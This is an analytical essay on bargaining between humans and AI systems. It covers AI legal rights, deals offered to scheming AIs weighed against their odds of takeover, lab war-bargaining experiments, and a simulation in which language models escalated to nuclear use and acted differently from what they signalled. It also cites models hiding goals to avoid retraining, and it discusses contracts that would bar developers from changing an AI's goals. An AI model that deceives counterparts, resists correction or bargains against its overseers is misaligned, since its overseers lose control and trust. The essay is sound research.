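- The AI's output is proportional to its capability and its share of the resources. Without human labour and infrastructure, it is only a fraction θ as productive.
- The AI may give some weight to human welfare, which the paper calls its alignment.

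Suppose this weight is zero. With all the resources but no human help, the AI produces θ of its maximum output. If it gives humans a share x in return for their help, it produces 1 − x. The AI therefore gains only if x is below 1 − θ, and humans gain only if x is above h. A deal that benefits both exists only if θ < 1 − h. (The human share must also be enough to keep human labour and institutions going, but in the illustration this takes only 0.05.)

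When h is one third, cooperation can benefit both sides until the AI is two-thirds as productive alone as it is with human help. The AI's capability does not affect this threshold because it multiplies output equally with and without human help, so a very capable AI can still be a good partner if it depends on people.

But the AI may bargain too well for humans to get such a deal. In the paper's illustration, the AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more independent, and humans fall below their old standard of living once the AI is about 34% as productive alone as with humans. The exact figure depends on the chosen parameters, but the example shows that humans can end up worse off even while the AI still needs them.

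Humans could also gain leverage by threatening to damage the AI's output. A fully independent AI that gives no weight to human welfare will accept a deal that leaves humans better off than before only if humans could otherwise destroy more than a share h of its output. The relationship would then no longer be mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if humans did not exist. The paper also assumes that a given threat matters less as the AI becomes more productive.

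Once humans lose this leverage, only alignment can keep them above their old standard of living. In the illustration, an independent AI with all the bargaining power must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.90 out of 1 if it produces 10 per unit of resources, and about 0.999 if it produces 1,000. This result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. In simulations, about 42% of cases required a weight of at least 0.9 with this assumption, and none did without it.

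The model also includes a commitment problem. Humans may halt an AI before it becomes independent because it can't reliably promise them a good share later, even though both sides would gain if it could. In one example, these wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI gave human welfare no weight. The figure rose to 86% at a weight of 0.8, because humans already had a better deal and so had more to lose. The halts disappeared only when alignment was nearly perfect.

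Some humans would have more leverage than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. But a small group that controlled the supply of chips could prosper long after most people had lost their bargaining power.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Several proposals try to make cooperation worthwhile for an AI even if its goals conflict with human goals. They depend on different people to enforce the deal:

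| | Legal rights | Promises held by a trust | A public honesty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI gives | Goods or services, such as a new vaccine | Safe and useful work for a fixed term | Nothing directly, but it can consider offers seriously |
| What the AI gets | Money or computing power that it owns | Assets that trustees later use for its aims | Offers that it has reason to believe |
| Who enforces the deal | Courts | Trustees, with courts to hold them to their duties | The company, out of principle or concern for its reputation |
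| How humans check | They test what the AI delivers | They review the AI's conduct before paying | They check what the AI does under each deal |
| How the AI checks | It sees whether it can use the payment | It needs evidence that the trust exists and will last | It compares the company's past promises with what the company did |

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein start from a Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and an AI, in which each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both live in peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. They argue that threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects humans to switch it off or retrain it.

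They also considered a right not to be deleted, which would still allow humans to make the AI work for them. In one version, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys, and humans get 3,500. But this can fail if attacking is only slightly less profitable. If a lone attacker gets 3,999, the AI would have to receive more than 1,000 to obey, leaving humans with less than 2,999. Humans would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but the AI could then gain by attacking. Each improvement in how humans treat the AI also reduces their own payoff, so the AI has reason to doubt that the improvements will last.

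Trade between humans and AI systems benefits both sides. Suppose an AI offers to develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Without a court, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides do better by performing. The AI would also need the right to own its earnings and to sue people who damaged it or its property, as corporations already can.

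No court could enforce a contract not to attack, because the attacker might destroy the court or leave nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a long series of small deals that neither side wants to lose. If each deal is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 deals are worth slightly more than the attack.

This calculation treats distant deals as worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of deals required, but this is true only if the discount is small enough, which in their example means below 0.06% per deal. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. More valuable deals would allow a larger discount.

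Even when peaceful trade is valuable, each side would attack if it expected the other to attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Rights can therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a problem of trust, but they don't guarantee peace.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could not easily replace one another's labour, whereas AIs might easily replace human labour.

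Salib and Goldstein reply that humans may remain better than AIs at some physical tasks for a long time. Even if AIs become better at everything, humans may have a comparative advantage, meaning that AIs gain by leaving some work to humans and spending their own time on something more valuable. But *Human-AI Mutualism* shows that the value of human work must exceed the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before, not just be above zero.

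### Whether rights speed the shift in power

An AI that can own property can save its earnings and buy more computing power. Trade could therefore help it stop needing humans sooner, and people who foresee this might attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to trade avoid this danger because both sides gain from trade.

Trade can make both sides richer while making one much stronger. In Powell's model, a sudden gain in power leads to war if it is large compared with what the war would destroy. If trade means that war would destroy half of what the parties value instead of a fifth, no shift in power is large enough to make war certain. If trade raises the destruction only slightly but suddenly makes the AI much stronger, it makes war more likely. Small, steady deals are therefore safer than one large transfer of computing power.

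Courts are also useful only while both sides have to obey them. *Human-AI Mutualism* argues that once humans lose their leverage, any law that still protects them must depend on another AI or on a constraint built into the AI itself. Humans would then have to trust whatever enforced the law.

### Promises that an AI can believe

Developers could make some deals before the law changes. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans promise to compensate them later if they turn out to have complied.

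Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over but could help prevent later, more dangerous AIs from doing so. A small offer should satisfy such an AI. If it has a 1% chance of seizing everything it wants, it should accept a reliable offer worth slightly more than 1% of that. If it thinks humans are only 25% likely to keep their promise, they must offer more than 4%. At that level of trust, an AI with a 40% chance of success would reject any offer, because even a promise of everything it wants would be worth only 25% of that to it.

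An AI has good reason to doubt such offers. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them and that developers have extensive control over what AIs see and believe. An offer might be another test, and the evidence supporting it might be fake. An AI that only receives short, edited texts could hardly tell a real offer from a test. One that can browse the internet and talk to many people would be harder to fool, because the developer would have to fake much more.

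Lukas Finnveden has suggested that companies publish a policy explaining when they intend to be honest with AIs. A company could still use false scenarios in tests but promise never to lie when it makes a serious offer. This works only if the AI believes the company has really adopted the policy. The company could build a track record by making small promises and publicly keeping them, but the first AIs to receive offers would have little evidence to go on.

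A company may also lose interest in paying once the AI has done its work. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that appealing to people's moral intuitions would give them another reason to keep their promises and might win support from people who favour AI rights. A trust would make the AI less dependent on the company's goodwill, but the AI would still have to rely on the trustees, or the courts that supervise them, to do what the company promised.

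*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that an AI would probably not value keeping promises for its own sake. Its example is a deal in which humanity lets a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a large share of the universe's resources. Humans would have to keep their side of the deal first and would then have no way to make the AI keep its side. The objection is much weaker when the AI works first and humans pay later, as in Nardo's proposal, because the AI then takes most of the risk. Humans would still have to find out whether it did the work honestly.

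### Who the other party is

These deals also require an AI whose aims last long enough for humans to reward it. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which language models deceived people or hid their goals to avoid having them changed. But some of this deception served objectives specific to one context, and a model given different instructions might have pursued something else. Such a model might agree to a deal but no longer value the reward by the time it arrived.

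Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI does not need feelings or consciousness to respond to incentives, as long as it behaves as though it has goals. This is a good answer to doubts about AI consciousness, but it does not show that the goals are stable. If the AI is paid immediately for a single service, its goals need to last only until the exchange is complete. A promise of payment several years later requires much more stability, especially if the developer has replaced the model by then.

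Human control over AIs also makes bargaining difficult because a developer can copy an AI, make a different offer to each copy, and find the least it will accept. The AI can't do the same to the developer. In the earlier demand example, A took everything B would concede once A knew B's costs, and a developer could do much the same to an AI.

The developer could also try to retrain the AI to accept less. A deal is useful only if retraining cannot reliably give the AI the goals the developer wants. But once there is a deal, the AI could see an attempt at retraining as a breach. The developer might therefore have to promise in the contract not to change the AI's goals without its consent, which would prevent the developer from correcting mistakes.

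It is also unclear whether identical copies of an AI system are one party or many. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate, but they leave open how to count AIs in general. If the copies compete to sell the same service, they could undercut one another as human suppliers do. A court would have to decide whether paying one copy settles the debt to all of them, and whether one copy's breach frees humans from their promises to the rest.

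## Experiments with people and language models

Bargaining models explain why a party might prefer war to a deal, but real people and AI systems may not behave as the models predict. History is a poor test of the models because nobody can rerun a war with one of its causes removed or easily measure how much a leader cared about the future. Political scientists have therefore recreated the causes of war in simple laboratory games. Researchers have also begun to place language models in simulated crises.

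### Separating the two causes

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased how often people fought. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference.

This fits Powell's argument that a large shift in power can cause war even between well-informed sides. But the result doesn't show that private information is harmless when power is stable, the case Fey and Ramsay's theorems cover. An experiment can also miss a real effect if people already fight so often that there is little room for an increase.

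Quek also examined Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War to check whether the laboratory result about commitment was realistic, and concluded that the historical evidence was consistent with it.

### When a longer future leads to more fighting

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the prospect of further dealings tends to encourage cooperation, because a player who cheats today risks losing the other side's cooperation tomorrow. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether that prospect discourages cooperation when one side is growing stronger.

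In each period of the experiment, A offers B a share of a new prize worth 1, and B accepts or fights. The winner of a fight gets every prize for the rest of the game. Fighting costs each side 0.2. A would win a fight with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in any later period. Both players know these numbers, so neither has private information about strength or costs.

Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each period. When this chance is 0.3, the game lasts 1.43 periods on average. When it is 0.7, the game lasts 3.33 periods on average, so B has more to lose from A's future strength. The table shows what B can expect at the start, assuming that A will later offer only as much as B could get by fighting:

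| | Short game (0.3) | Long game (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| B fights at once | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| B accepts the whole first prize | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| Smallest first offer that B should accept | 0.73 | None |

In the long game, B should fight even if A offers the whole of the first prize.

Tingley recruited 72 students, half for each game, and paid them according to their results. Each student played against the 11 others in the session and then played them all again. In this second set of matches, B rejected 63% of first offers in the long game and 51% in the short one. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but these figures include low offers that B should reject in either game. When A offered at least 0.7, B rejected 61% of offers in the long game and 35% in the short one, a difference much harder to explain by chance (p < 0.01).

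The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overestimates its size. It predicts that B will reject every offer in the long game and accept every sufficiently generous one in the short game.

The short game also shows that people may fight when neither private information nor shifting power rules out a deal. About half of first offers still led to a fight. One reason is that A offered too little, 0.63 on average. But B also refused more than a third of offers of 0.7 or more. (An offer of exactly 0.7 is slightly too low, but B gains only about 0.03 by refusing it.)

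The students played closer to the theory as they gained experience. For offers of at least 0.7, the gap between the two games grew from 19 percentage points in the first set of matches to 26 in the second. Tingley also ran the long game with a game theory class. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9% more likely to reject a first offer than those who played before it, but the margin of error included no effect.

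The short and long games are harder to compare because they also differed in how much fighting reduced the total payoff relative to what was at stake. Fighting always reduced the two sides' combined payoff by 0.4, which was about 28% of the total they could expect to divide in the short game but only 12% in the long one. The theory would predict the same pattern if these percentages were equal, but some students may have fought less in the short game simply because the loss seemed large.

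Tingley's result is relevant to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to keep the peace between humans and AIs through a long series of small deals. If power is stable, a longer series gives both sides more to lose by fighting. If humans expect the AI to become much stronger, a longer future also means more years under terms that are bad for them, which gives them a reason to fight early.

### Emotions and voluntary compliance

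*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) describes two more laboratory experiments on changes in bargaining power. They measured emotional arousal through changes in participants' skin conductance. Participants rejected offers, as the theory predicts. If emotions contribute to such rejections, results from people may be a poor guide to how AI systems would behave, even with the same incentives.

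People can also be more peaceful than the theory predicts. Powell argued that a lottery over an indivisible prize can't prevent war unless the loser is bound to accept the result. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* describes an experiment in which people could ignore the outcome of a procedure for settling their conflict and fight, but they often accepted the outcome.

This is mildly encouraging for simulated conflicts and token games, which also depend on the loser keeping a promise. But the loser of a laboratory game gives up far less than a state that loses territory. An AI system might also lack whatever leads people to keep agreements that nobody enforces, such as a sense of obligation.

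### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since superseded all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine were open-ended.

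On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored surrender at −95, a return to the starting position at 0 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more severe one to represent an accident or unauthorised attack. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was an accident.

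The table shows each model's wins in its 12 games against the other two models. The percentages also include games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

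GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

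Payne calls the lack of concessions remarkable and somewhat alarming. Training may make models unable to concede, or they may think any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules may also explain part of it. Every game had a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, and a nuclear strike could win, so a model that conceded moved closer to losing. Settling offers much less gain in such a contest than in the disputes in Fearon's model, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would miss a deal that both sides prefer.

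The earlier experiment in which language-model agents could only attack or do nothing had a similar problem.

### Deadlines and mistaken beliefs

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175 without a deadline, which is about the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one.

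A losing side close to a deadline resembles the declining side in Powell's model. It will soon have no way to change the result, so it gains little by waiting. But the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have affected the models' behavior. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the time limit is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

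GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to foresee the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out a recent threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that it would not launch one.

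These mistakes are an example of the private information problem. Each opponent had to infer GPT-5.2's willingness to fight from its past conduct, and its conduct without time pressure was poor evidence of how it would act under pressure. In the earlier demand example, A risks war when it thinks B is probably the type that minds fighting. Opponents of a model that looks timid in most situations could make the same miscalculation, even without deliberate deception by the model.

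### What the models announced and what they did

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low. It did more than it had signalled in 70% of its actions at middle levels of escalation and 60% at high levels. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

Across all levels, Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals 72–75% of the time, and Gemini's did 50% of the time. Opponents judged Claude's signals highly credible in 51% of their assessments and not credible in 8%. For Gemini, both figures were 21%.

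Fearon acknowledged that parties who expect to meet often may want a reputation for honesty. Such a reputation may not be enough, because Claude's honesty in small matters was a poor guide to what it would do when more was at stake. When its words and actions didn't match, Claude usually understated how far it would go, whereas the weak party in the demand example bluffs by pretending to be tough. Understatement makes an attack more surprising but can't persuade an opponent to concede.

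Payne describes this pattern as deliberate deception, though the evidence for intent is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. He quotes Claude explaining that it was escalating far beyond its opponent's predicted action because its military position was catastrophic. But the simulation required every model to explain any difference between its forecast and its action, and in this explanation Claude did not mention misleading the opponent. Claude may have sent a moderate signal and chosen a severe action without planning to deceive anyone, although the result would be the same for an opponent that relied on the signal.

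One of Payne's examples of cunning by GPT-5.2 is also less clear than it looks. After 18 turns of mostly restrained behaviour, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, but the accident rule turned it into all-out nuclear war. On the turn before, GPT-5.2 had signalled a more escalatory action than it took.

Payne also found that when both sides were highly credible, conflict accelerated. This supports the earlier concern that making commitments more believable can strengthen threats as well as promises. But the simulation tests only part of that concern, because the models could not bind themselves to a promise.

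### How much weight the crisis results can bear

Twenty-one games are enough to show that something can happen, but often too few to show how common it is. A model with an even chance of winning each game would win at least 8 of 12 about 19% of the time, so Claude's lead in the tournament could easily be luck. The change in GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons is much less likely to be luck, because a split as extreme as one of six games against eight of eight would occur about 0.3% of the time if deadlines made no difference and the games were independent.

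The results may also depend on the instructions. Payne told the models to assess credibility, predict the opponent's behaviour and examine their own judgement on every turn, which may have encouraged them to reason like players in a strategic contest. One of the two fictional leaders also had a risk-tolerant style. A model playing this leader may take risks because the role calls for it, and might not take the same risks when advising a government or negotiating for a company.

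The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and small changes in the scenario's framing had a large effect on their behavior. Those models are older than the ones in Payne's tournament.

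Payne also cites a 2025 study he carried out with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. Claude was more flexible. Payne sees similar personalities in the nuclear crises, although those involved newer models. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that such descriptions hold only in some situations.

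### Testing for commitments that rule out SPIs

None of these experiments shows whether language models would use safe Pareto improvements or make commitments that exclude them. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test this. DiGiovanni's agenda lists several kinds of failure to look for:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for one.
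- It fails to suggest an SPI in a situation where one is clearly advisable.
- It reads a definition of SPIs but still gives wrong answers about whether something is an SPI.
- It rejects an SPI because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives.
- It treats a question that experts dispute as settled.
- It makes a high-stakes commitment without looking into alternatives, although it has the time and tools to do so.

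The tests have to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement. In Kovarik's example, bandits might keep their real weapons because they expect merchants to resist harmless ones. This is a serious objection, so a good test shouldn't fail a model that gives it as a reason for refusing an SPI. But a model would be mistaken if it refused on the grounds that an SPI requires both sides to agree on a fair split.

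The Center plans to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which language-model agents delegate to other agents. It may then use more realistic environments, including Project Kahn, Payne's nuclear simulation. It also wants to find out whether simple measures, such as giving a model good material about SPIs, lead to better behaviour.

The public results are still preliminary. The agenda links to one early example, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has since posted what it calls a brief report on its initial work. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow, next steps and a rough idea of what should count as clearly bad behaviour. The code is in a private repository, which DiGiovanni offers to share with collaborators. So far this is a measurement plan and some first attempts, and it is too early to infer from it how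 often current models make such commitments.

### From tests to systems with real stakes

Testing can show that a model is capable of a harmful mistake, but it is much harder to show that a model is safe. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of finding no failure. It would take about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and all of them would have to resemble the situations the model will later face.

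GPT-5.2 illustrates the last problem. Someone who tested it only in crises without deadlines would have concluded that it rarely uses nuclear weapons. Testers now know to include deadlines, but they may still miss other conditions that affect a model's behavior.

Future systems will also differ from those researchers can test today. They may understand bargaining better, be able to make binding commitments, or recognise that a crisis is simulated. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it is unclear how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones. The Center still expects to learn from improving the tests, and thinks that concrete examples would help safety teams at AI companies. If it learns less from the tests than it hopes, it plans to put more effort into theory and preparing to use AI research assistants.

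The low stakes in these experiments also make them hard to compare with real conflicts. Students in Tingley's experiment could lose a few dollars, and the language models in Payne's tournament lost nothing outside the game. An AI negotiating for a government would have different instructions, might have people checking its decisions, and could cause irreversible losses. These differences could make it more careful or create the kind of time pressure that preceded GPT-5.2's most aggressive choices.

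Researchers can still learn a good deal by changing one feature of a negotiation and keeping the rest the same, as Tingley did with the length of the game. For example, the same model could negotiate many times over the same resource, with failure leading to a costly fight in half of the negotiations and a less damaging simulated fight in the other half. If the model demanded 50% of the resource when facing the costly fight and 60% when facing the simulated one, this would be direct evidence of the moral hazard that could lead a counterpart to refuse an SPI. The result would apply only to that model and setting, but developers could repeat the test on each new model before letting it negotiate.
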